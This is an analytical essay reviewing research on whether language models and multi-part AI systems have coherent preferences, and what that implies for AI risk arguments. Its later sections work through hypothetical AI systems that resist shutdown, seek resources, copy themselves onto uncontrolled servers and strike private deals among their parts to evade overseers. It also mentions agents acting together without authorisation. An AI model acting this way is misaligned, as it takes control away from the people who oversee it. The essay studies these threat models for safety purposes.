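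If developers made exploitation part of training, sure losses would change a model's weights directly. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes doing this with a bounded version of the Dutch-book loss as the training objective. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a similar penalty for choices that break the axioms of a representation theorem. Such training would put pressure on the whole network, because the same weights produce all its inconsistent answers.

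The reward model already imposes one kind of coherence. It gives each answer a single score, so its ranking has no cycles, even if most of the people who judged the answers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves a lower bound on the probability of such cycles when preferences are random, and the bound rises with the number of answers. For example, thirty answers can be split into ten separate trios. If three judges rank the answers at random, each trio has a 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the chance of at least one cycle is over 40%. Training on the reward model's scores can then give the network a more coherent ranking than its judges have as a group. If the judges' majority preferences cycle, though, some majority will disagree with part of that ranking.

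### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each prompt offered a model two descriptions and told it to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, combined the answers and fitted a utility function to them. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, with mean μₓ and standard deviation σₓ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

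Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Utility functions fit the choices of larger models better. Among three outcomes picked at random, the largest models' choices formed a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

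Coherence arguments would lead one to expect this trend, but exploitation is probably not its cause, since ordinary training includes no trader to exploit the model. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities resemble one another, and they suspect overlapping training data is the reason.

The test provides little evidence about preferential gaps because the prompt forces a choice. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive, consistent answers as a sign of completeness, but a model that splits its answers evenly between two outcomes might be indifferent or might have a gap. To find out which, researchers would have to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the split changes.

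Larger models did not become more coherent in every respect. When models chose between $1,000 now and other sums up to five years later, hyperbolic discounting described the larger models' choices better and constant discounting described them worse. Jackson and Yariv derived this pattern from parts that differ in patience, and it can expose a system to a money pump. *Behavioral Economics of AI* also reports that advanced large models were often rational in tasks about beliefs, but that more advanced or larger models answered more like humans in tasks about preferences.

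Averaging may also have made the models look more consistent than they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including loyalty and sanctity. With six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, each model produced 12 sets of choices, which makes 60 in total. The researchers tested each set in three ways:

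| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| One ranking agrees with at least half of the model's choices on every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking agrees with at least nine tenths of its choices on every pair | 8 of 60 |
| The choices could come from switching at random between several rankings | 13 of 60 |

The first result is much better than chance. If a coin toss had decided the model's preference in each of the 21 pairs, about one set in 400 would have passed. But the rankings were unstable. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, Grok's worst violation became its second least bad.

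When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed the first and third tests, with nearly the same ranking. For three of them, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in their separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also average over the order of the options, so part of the consistency they found may come from averaging. Averaging is a sensible way to remove a habit of picking whichever option comes first, but a trader chooses the order of his offers and can profit from that habit. Wasson and colleagues measured the models' first word, and letting the models reason first might have made the rankings steadier.

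### One ranking or several?

Inconsistent answers could come from noise around one ranking or from several rankings that are each consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young tried to tell these apart in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items in each task.

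Suppose a model has one ranking and the noise is the same for every item. If it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

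Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several rankings, picked at random. They call this picture a "parliament of thoughts". The fitted model often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. In the car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, though the method becomes less reliable at around five.

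A model's several rankings may not represent competing values. Explaining OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations also took about 4.9 rankings, even though only one ranking is correct, so some of the rankings probably reflect patchy knowledge. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings.

They also say their test rejects the utility model in *Utility Engineering*. But that model allows some outcomes to be noisier than others, so it can break the rule without any cycles. Suppose A's utility has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 5, while B and C stay very close to 1 and 0. The model then almost always picks B over C but picks A over C only about 66% of the time.

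### When would parts of a network gain by joining?

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theory of what could hold several parts together in one network. They treat each part as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next words, and assume that a part favours the outcomes it thinks likely. Its score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. The whole combines its parts by logarithmic pooling:

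P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to 1, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The whole's score is then a weighted sum of its parts' scores, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Many networks also work this way, adding up contributions to each word's score before turning the scores into probabilities.

A part gains from joining if it expects a higher score when the whole picks the outcome than when it picks alone:

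Σ P(o) × log Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o) × log Pᵢ(o)

With only two possible outcomes, two parts that differ can never both gain. If one part gives outcome A an 80% chance and the other gives it 60%, an equal-weight pool gives it about 71%. The second part gains because A, its favourite, has become more likely, but the first loses. If the two parts have different favourites, both lose.

With three or more outcomes, every part can gain. In the example below, two parts agree on C and disagree about the rest.

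| Who picks the outcome | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 alone | 8% | 2% | 90% | −0.375 for part 1 |
| Part 2 alone | 2% | 8% | 90% | −0.375 for part 2 |
| Logarithmic pool | 4.1% | 4.1% | 91.8% | −0.360 for each |
| Simple average | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.417 for each |

Multiplying probabilities penalises any outcome that either part thinks unlikely, so the pool puts more weight on their shared favourite.

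A simple average cannot make every part better off. Averaging is like drawing one part at random and then drawing the outcome from that part's distribution. When the outcome comes from part 2's distribution, part 1's expected score is no higher than part 2's, and vice versa. The weighted average of the parts' scores therefore cannot exceed what they would average by acting alone, and it is lower if their distributions differ. Chawla and colleagues' parliament, which draws one ranking at random for each answer, works much like this average.

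Lee and colleagues prove several further results:

- An observer can split any distribution into any number of different parts whose pool gives the original back.
- Some sets of parts are incompatible, meaning that no choice of weights makes all of them gain.
- A part may gain from joining a whole while one of its own subparts loses.
- If every part of some whole gains, then for any whole with a close enough distribution there are also parts that all gain.

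They use the theory to explain the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to be helpful seems to make the opposite character easier to bring out. Suppose training gives more weight to a helpful part but must leave the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged. If the other parts that pull in the helpful direction keep their weights, a part that pulls the other way must gain weight to cancel the difference. This holds approximately, for small changes in the parts' weights.

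None of this shows that trained networks contain such parts. An observer can split any distribution, so finding a split is no evidence that the network itself is divided that way. Similarly, Wentworth's theorem could describe a person with preferential gaps as a committee. Lee and colleagues say that the parts they describe need not correspond to identifiable circuits or personas, and that names like "Waluigi" are only heuristic.

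The theory is also only weakly linked to training. Lee and colleagues chose the logarithmic score because training uses it. But training scores the whole network's predictions of text that people wrote, while a part's score in the theory depends on outcomes that the pool itself produces. Ordinary training does not raise the score of a part that gains from joining the pool, so the theory identifies which coalitions could be stable but does not show that training creates them.

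### Many copies of one model

A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Each copy works on its own task, and its operator or users may judge how well it does, but the weights normally stay the same while the copies are running. The copies answer differently because each sees different text and the software usually picks words partly at random. If the copies spend the operator's money and incur a sure loss, the operator bears it and can change the copies' instructions or limit their spending. The loss changes the weights only if the developer learns of it and trains on it.

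Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how much a bettor could win from inconsistent copies of a model. They asked 15 models for the probability that a share's next-day return would fall within various ranges, using data on 100 combinations of share and date. In the main experiment, they asked every question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but gave the combined range 81.67%. A bettor who bought a third of a unit on each of the two ranges and sold a third of a unit on the combined range would make about 1.1 cents per dollar staked, whatever the share did.

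Andrews and Sarkar used the models' stated probabilities to calculate how much profit someone could guarantee by betting against them, though no model placed a bet. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. It was higher when the questions linked two shares or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could raise it tenfold. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, which fits the idea that training for accuracy produces some coherence as a side effect.

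Models can also contradict themselves about which of two gambles they value more. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes a preregistered experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In separate sessions, each model chose between two gambles and stated the price it would accept for each. The choice and the prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. When they disagreed, the model had usually chosen the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one.

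Suppose a copy would sell the safe gamble for $230 and the risky one for $260. A trader could swap his safe gamble for the copy's risky one, buy back the safe one for $230 and sell the copy the risky one for $260. The copy would then hold the risky gamble again but be $30 poorer. This works only if the copy would buy a gamble at its selling price, which the experiment did not test. Direct tests, in which a model receives a series of offers and pays for each swap it accepts, seem to be rare, and none of the experiments described here is one.

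A trader who can keep opening new sessions with a model may be able to take money from its operator even if no copy of the model has cyclic preferences. Suppose the model favours A over B by more than a penny in half of its sessions, and B over A by as much in the other half. The trader offers to give the operator B in exchange for A and a penny until a copy accepts, then offers the reverse swap, also for a penny, until another copy accepts. Each copy made a trade that fitted its own ranking, but the operator has paid two pennies and is back to holding A. A shared record of past trades would let the copies refuse the second swap.

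In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's error into bias, the error of its average answer, and variance, how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes are all random scores 1. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually sampling at least 30 attempts at each question.

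The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the models' reasoning. It was also higher in the longer half of attempts at the same question, though accuracy was similar in both halves. On a test of general knowledge, larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions and, if anything, more incoherent on the hardest.

Critics objected to the conclusion that advanced AI is more likely to fail erratically than to pursue a wrong goal. RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all its error is variance, but it could still be pursuing a harmful goal. He also notes that a rock is extremely coherent by the same measure. A commenter on that post who appears to be one of the paper's researchers agreed that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for alignment.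 *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models would also fit the main results.

These objections seem right about goals, since a system can choose as if maximising one utility function and still make random mistakes. But variance still matters for copies, because it measures how much they disagree. Averaging the answers of E copies divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, so a group of copies that pools its answers can be more consistent than any one copy. Hägele and colleagues doubt that averaging will help much with actions in the world, because a system often cannot undo them and try again.

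Competition between models puts only weak pressure on them to be coherent. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) cites the argument that markets may drive out people with intransitive preferences. But when a model trades badly, the customer loses the money. The developer loses only if customers notice and switch to another model, and they may not switch if the alternatives are just as inconsistent.

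### Teams of different models and tools

An operator usually judges a team of AI models by whether it finishes its task. If the team fails, the operator can rewrite the instructions, replace a model or add a check on spending. The models' weights may belong to several developers, none of whom sees the team's accounts. A sure loss might therefore change how the team makes decisions without making any model more coherent. For example, the operator might require two models to approve each purchase, giving each a veto.

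Giving models different roles may make their choices less consistent. *Revealed Rationality* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. In each of four kinds of task, it averaged over 0.997 on an efficiency index where 1 means that its choices never contradict each other. People scored lower in comparable experiments, although the tasks were simple. But in a 2025 study by Wen, assigning a model a role such as biotechnology expert or economist made its choices substantially less consistent. Operators often assign such roles to the models in a team, but Wen's result concerns the choices of models in a role, not the joint choices of a team.

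Some experiments have language models trade with each other. In *LLM Trading* (2025), the traders were either copies of the same model or a mixture of models, and they priced an asset near its fundamental value. As with the couple who bet on rain, agreement on a price does not mean the traders share a goal. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) has copies of Llama 3.1 8B trade on the answers to questions, and tells some of them to work out the truth and bet against it. This can show whether saboteurs mislead a market, but the saboteurs are not trying to make a profit.

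No one seems to have tested whether an outsider can exploit a team of models, counted majority cycles in panels of models, or recorded how often a panel ends up with an option that every member likes less than another it could have had. Researchers could run the earlier committee money pump on three models that share a budget and vote on each offer. They could vary the order of the offers, whether the models talk before voting, and whether they keep a record of what they have refused. The trader would also need to make some offers that benefit the whole team, because a team that refused everything would never lose money.

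## How far do arguments for AI risk based on coherence reach?

The first arguments that used coherence to predict danger from AI concerned much more capable systems than today's language models. Omohundro (2008) argued that systems able to improve themselves would try to act approximately like rational economic agents, and that almost all of them would then protect their goals, protect themselves and acquire resources. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Because it can't play once it is turned off, it would try to stop people from unplugging it. It would also try to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

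Yudkowsky defends the first half of this argument in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. The full argument has five steps, and each assumes a single chooser.

1. A system that isn't coherent sometimes follows dominated strategies. This assumes that one set of preferences governs its choices and that its losses come out of one store of resources.
2. Whoever improves the system, including the system itself, removes dominated strategies that are cheap to find and fix. This assumes that whoever notices a loss can change the whole system and not just one part.
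3. A sufficiently capable system therefore chooses as if maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function. This assumes that the improvements settle conflicts between parts as well as inconsistencies within each part.
4. Almost any utility function scores higher with more energy, matter and computing power, so the system seeks them. This assumes that resources serve the same goal whichever part holds them.
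5. Almost any utility function scores lower if people turn the system off or give it different goals, so the system resists both. This assumes that the system has one goal to protect, whereas one part might welcome a change in another part's goals.

Omohundro considered systems made of parts and said that global irrationality often comes from a conflict between two or more "local rationalities", but he treated this as a flaw that a capable system would remove.

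Yudkowsky's version of the third step is also weaker than the one above. He accepts that perfect coherence takes too much computation. For example, an agent might give a theorem a lower probability than it gives to the theorem and a helpful lemma together, because the lemma leads it to think of the proof. He expects only that people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in advance, since a system much more capable than they are could also find and remove it.

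### Four kinds of system

Suppose an AI system that runs a warehouse has three coherent parts, whose goals are fast deliveries, undamaged goods and low costs. The company plans to turn the system off on Friday. An outsider offers to copy it onto a server that the company doesn't control, where it could keep managing deliveries, with the rent paid from the warehouse's budget. If being turned off scores 0, the delivery part scores this offer at 4, the damage part at 1 and the cost part at −2.

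If the system is a coherent whole that adds up the three scores, the total is 3 and it accepts. All five steps apply to the whole, but not to its parts. The whole would protect the goal of low costs, but it would replace the cost part with better software that pursued the same goal. An overseer would see consistent choices. Someone who learned how much the system would give up for one more day of running could predict much of its other behavior, unless it had a reason to hide its preferences.

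Now suppose that the three parts are separate but can make commitments. The cost part objects to the offer, so the delivery part promises to use a slower, cheaper haulier once they are on the new server. The delivery part loses 2 points from this promise and the cost part gains 3. The parts then expect to gain 2, 1 and 1, and they all agree to the copying. If they can make such deals about everything, the whole seeks resources and resists shutdown much as a single agent would, but it is protecting the agreement among its parts. Where the parts disagree about facts, an efficient agreement gives more weight over time to whichever part forecasts better, so the system's priorities will shift. An overseer who saw them shift might wrongly conclude that the system had no lasting aims and would not resist changes to its goals. A part might also accept changes to its own goals if the others compensated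 it.

If each part has a veto and they can't make binding deals, the cost part blocks the copying. The whole still takes any resources that no part minds having, so it would accept the server if someone offered it for free. Whether it resists shutdown depends on what happens when the parts disagree. If the company can simply cut the power, the cost part can veto any attempt to prevent it. But if the company needs the system to hand over its passwords first, the delivery part can refuse. An overseer would mostly see inaction in both cases and might mistake it for indifference. Each part still has its own reasons to seek resources and to get around the other parts' vetoes.

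If the parts vote, the copying passes by two to one. The system might resist shutdown this way one day and vote to return to the company's control the next, if someone offered it different options. The second vote would help little if the first had consequences that nobody could undo. If the parts have separate budgets and don't vote, the third step gives no reason to expect the system as a whole to have any goal, but the full argument still applies to the delivery part, which can rent a server itself. An overseer who looked only at the warehouse's overall results might miss the rent, but one who checked each part's spending would see it.

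An incoherent whole can therefore be as dangerous as a coherent one, depending on what its parts can do without one another's consent.

### Coherence without a goal

The last two steps need more than coherence. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that any behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that an agent could always have a utility function that ranks its observed history of behaviour above every other. Coherence arguments therefore rule out no behaviour, including behaviour that nobody would call goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes goal-directed behaviour as consistently making favoured outcomes more likely. A robot that only twitches doesn't do this, but it perfectly maximises a utility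 function that rewards twitching.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, tried to state the claim so that it would have some content, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He considered two kinds of outcomes that an agent might have preferences about:

- States of the world at a single moment. An agent that pays to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco seems incoherent, because it has paid to return to the same state.
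- Whole histories of the world from beginning to end. The same agent may simply like round trips, so no set of choices can count as incoherent.

Yudkowsky uses round trips like this as an example of incoherence, so he must mean something like the first kind of outcome. But Ngo knows of no theorem that requires an agent to care only about states, and people often don't. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single moment contains enough information to tell whether this has happened. Even the first kind of outcome doesn't fully rule out the excuse, because the traveller who returns to San Francisco is slightly older and has new memories. Ngo later wrote that he was no longer confident these two definitions were useful, though he still stood by his general argument.

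This matters for AI risk because a system could care about how it does things. For example, a system that wanted to complete each task with its operator's permission, within a fixed time and budget, would have preferences about histories. It could be perfectly coherent and still have no reason to seek resources beyond the budget.

Others think Shah's argument is right but incomplete. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls it technically sound but argues it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace argues that coherence arguments still describe a force that pushes systems towards goals. Shah accepts that the claim isn't empty if we can specify what a system would do in every situation it might face. He concludes that coherence arguments don't imply AI risk without further assumptions about the world or about which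 utility functions a system is likely to have.

An example in Yudkowsky's other Arbital essay shows how much such an assumption can add. Robert, a hospital administrator, can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that will save one child, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that will save three people. If he cares only about how many lives he saves, he must act as though he puts one consistent price on a life, apart from complications with options too large for his remaining budget. Otherwise he could save more people with the same money. This prediction about Robert depends on knowing what he wants and on his controlling the whole budget. If the transplant and kidney departments have separate budgets, the hospital may pay for the transplant and not the machine, even though each department spends its own money as well as it can.

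It is more useful to ask whether a composite system keeps producing the same kind of result when circumstances change than whether some utility function fits its behaviour. A company, for example, can keep making a profit while its departments contradict each other about almost everything else.

### Would a capable system bother to become coherent?

Bales doubts the second and third steps. He accepts that developers, competition and AI systems themselves will all push advanced AI to become more competent. But he thinks making a system fully immune to money pumps probably won't be worth it.

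The benefits of coherence are smaller than they look. As with Dutch books, a weakness does no harm until someone is able and willing to exploit it. If a system has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, nobody can exploit them without having some of the mineral. Coherence also doesn't protect against much more common ways of taking advantage of someone, such as fraud, threats or a better understanding of the stock market.

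Making a system more coherent takes work that developers could have put into making it better at finance, for instance. Perfect coherence also takes too much computation, as Yudkowsky accepts. A system could avoid this problem by using a coarser picture of the world, but it would then miss things that matter.

Bales also points to composite systems that competition has not made coherent. Company boards face strong commercial pressure, but many still decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Democracies compete with other states, but their preferences change when a new government takes office. Either the resulting losses are small, or these arrangements have benefits that outweigh them. He concludes that pressure against exploitation will push AI systems towards coherence, but not necessarily very far. The push should be strongest in situations that a system often faces and in which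 others are likely to exploit it.

Omohundro partly answers Bales's point about hypothetical exploiters. He agrees that markets and evolution act only on weaknesses that competitors currently exploit, but he expects a self-improving system to look for every weakness in its own design, including undiscovered ones, and to fix those it can with few resources. *AI prediction case study 5* questions whether such a system would go as far as he predicts, since the expected utility theorem does not directly imply that an AI system will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser.

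An incoherent system may also have reasons not to become coherent, a point Bales adapts from Williamson. Suppose the professor with the three contracts, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, could train a successor to negotiate for him. If the successor ranks the contracts A, B, C, it will pay to exchange C for A, which the professor would regard as paying to make things worse. In a composite system, a successor with a single ranking will also go against some part's preferences, and that part may try to prevent the system from building it.

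A more basic doubt is whether incoherent agents have reason to change. Suppose an agent is willing to either buy or sell an apple for $1, and also for $2. It will then buy an apple for $2 and sell it for $1, losing a dollar. But judging by its trades, $1 is as good to it as $2, so it is hard to say why it should see the loss as a reason to become more coherent rather than less.

Yudkowsky's description of the round trip on Arbital suggests a reply. The traveller spends $150 on taxis, and we can see that this is bad for the traveller only because we assume a coherent preference for money alongside the incoherent preferences about cities. An agent with one such preference can notice the waste even if its other preferences are incoherent. The same is true of a composite system whose parts share a budget. The parts may disagree about everything they buy, but none of them wants to pay for nothing,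 so they all have a reason to stop a money pump, even though they don't all have a reason to agree on one goal.

Even a coherent system might sometimes want to change its goals. Omohundro reports an example from Carl Shulman, in which a system gives itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even at a cost to itself, and lets others see this desire. Because the desire deters attacks, adopting it may serve the old goals better than keeping them unchanged. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) extend the idea to cooperating, bargaining, promising and resisting blackmail. Such changes help only if others can at least partly observe the system's utility function. Miller and colleagues think that highly competitive environments might lead advanced systems to adopt nearly the same utility function, one designed to influence others.

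This would make competing parts more alike, but it wouldn't necessarily unite them. Two parts that each value their own survival and resources have the same kind of utility function, but they can still compete for the same server.

### Leaving gaps on purpose

If capable systems don't have to be coherent, designers might be able to use incoherence to make them safer. Arbital allows that this might be possible, though difficult. Designers would have to contend with the pressures that shape the system in training and with any changes the system makes to itself or to other agents it builds.

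The best-developed example is Thornley's proposal to build agents that pursue their goals well but never give anything up to prevent or cause their own shutdown. Suppose an agent will make 10 paperclips if the company turns it off on Monday and 20 if it runs until Tuesday. By giving up one paperclip, it can tamper with the off switch and reduce the chance of a Monday shutdown from 50% to 10%.

| | Paperclips if it stops on Monday | Paperclips if it stops on Tuesday | Expected paperclips |
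|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Tamper with the switch | 9 | 19 | 18 |

An agent that maximises paperclips will tamper with its shutdown switch. Thornley would instead train the agent to have preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers 20 paperclips to 19 if both runs end on Tuesday, and 10 to 9 if both end on Monday, but it has a preferential gap between any run that ends on Monday and any run that ends on Tuesday. Tampering would leave it with fewer paperclips whichever day the run ended, so it leaves the switch alone. An agent that was indifferent between 10 paperclips on Monday and 20 on Tuesday would prefer 21 on Tuesday to 10 on Monday, and would give up resources to run longer.

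Thornley (2025) proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent acts as though it can't affect the chances of running for each length of time. He and his colleagues have also trained simple agents in small simulated mazes called grid worlds, with a reward that shrinks when the agent keeps choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to choose the length at random and to pursue their goal well whichever length they chose. They were far simpler than a language model, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if developers later trained them for something else.

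This proposal got Wentworth interested in completing the preferences of veto systems. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and Lorell argued that systems with preferential gaps gain by making contracts that fill them. They wrote that designers therefore either can't use the gaps for purposes like shutdown or have to find a way around this argument.

By this argument, the paperclip agent should sometimes give up 19 paperclips on Tuesday for 10 on Monday, and equally often give up 10 on Monday for 20 on Tuesday. The chance of a Monday shutdown stays the same, and the agent makes 20 paperclips in some cases where it would have made 19. But the agent now ranks 20 on Tuesday above 10 on Monday, so if it expected to stop on Monday with 10 paperclips, it would have a reason to interfere with the switch.

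The objection seems stronger against a group of parts with vetoes than against a single agent. Thornley's agent can often get the same gain by planning ahead, without a contract. A designer could also imitate the gap with a committee in which one part always wants to run longer, another always wants to stop sooner, and both have vetoes. Each would keep the other from touching the switch. The committee stops being safe if its parts can bargain, which is the collusion problem Petersen raised.

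It is harder to tell whether a gap in an agent's preferences will last when nothing protects it. Thornley accepts that an agent may be indifferent to having its gaps filled. Developers also have a commercial reason to prefer systems that finish their tasks, and if they keep the versions that stay on longest, they may remove the gaps without meaning to. A reward that supports the gaps could counteract this, but developers would have to keep using it in every later stage of training.

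Thornley's proposal also addresses only shutdown. The paperclip agent still prefers more paperclips to fewer in a run of any given length, so it may still seek resources. And if several such agents work together, each may accept its own shutdown but resist another's. A delivery agent that doesn't mind when it stops may use resources to keep the forklift agent running, because more parcels then go out before the delivery agent stops. The company could therefore find the team hard to turn off even if no agent resists its own shutdown. Designers would need to define the length of a run for the whole team, and it isn't obvious whether a run has ended when two of three agents have stopped.

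### Is a divided system safer?

The argument for dividing an AI system into parts is that large harmful projects usually need many kinds of access and skill. If no part has all of them and the parts have different goals, a part with a harmful plan has to persuade others, which may refuse or report it. Some researchers therefore propose building advanced AI from many limited agents and monitoring how they interact.

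Limiting each part of a system doesn't limit the whole to the same degree. A firm or a scientific community can do things that none of its members could do alone, without having a single utility function. A group of agents only has to agree on a plan for as long as it takes to carry out. In July 2026, AI agents under test acted together without authorisation. This was dangerous, but it doesn't show that the group as a whole was coherent.

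The protection gained by dividing a system into parts depends on whether one part can act alone and on how similar the parts are. Suppose a system has 20 parts, and each has a 2% chance of wanting to escape its overseers' control.

| | Parts that turn out independently of each other | Parts that all turn out the same |
|---|---|---|
| Any one part can escape alone | 33% | 2% |
| All 20 must take part | Practically zero | 2% |

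These are the chances that some escape attempt could go ahead, assuming that parts never help an escape they don't want. Dividing a system into different parts greatly lowers the chance when all of them have to cooperate. When any part can act alone, adding different parts makes an attempt much more likely, since one willing part is enough. When the parts are copies of one model, division makes little difference, because a flaw in one copy is probably in all of them.

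Real systems fall between these extremes. If any five parts are enough for an escape, a part that wants to escape needs to find only four others, and it can offer them something in return. They don't have to share its goal. In the warehouse, the cost part agreed to the copying because it wanted a cheaper haulier. An overseer who relies on disagreement between the parts should therefore try to prevent private deals, as well as limiting what each part can do alone. Preventing these deals will probably make the system less efficient, because the deals that let parts avoid waste are often the same kind that would let them evade control. A company whose competitors allow such deals will have a reason to allow them too.
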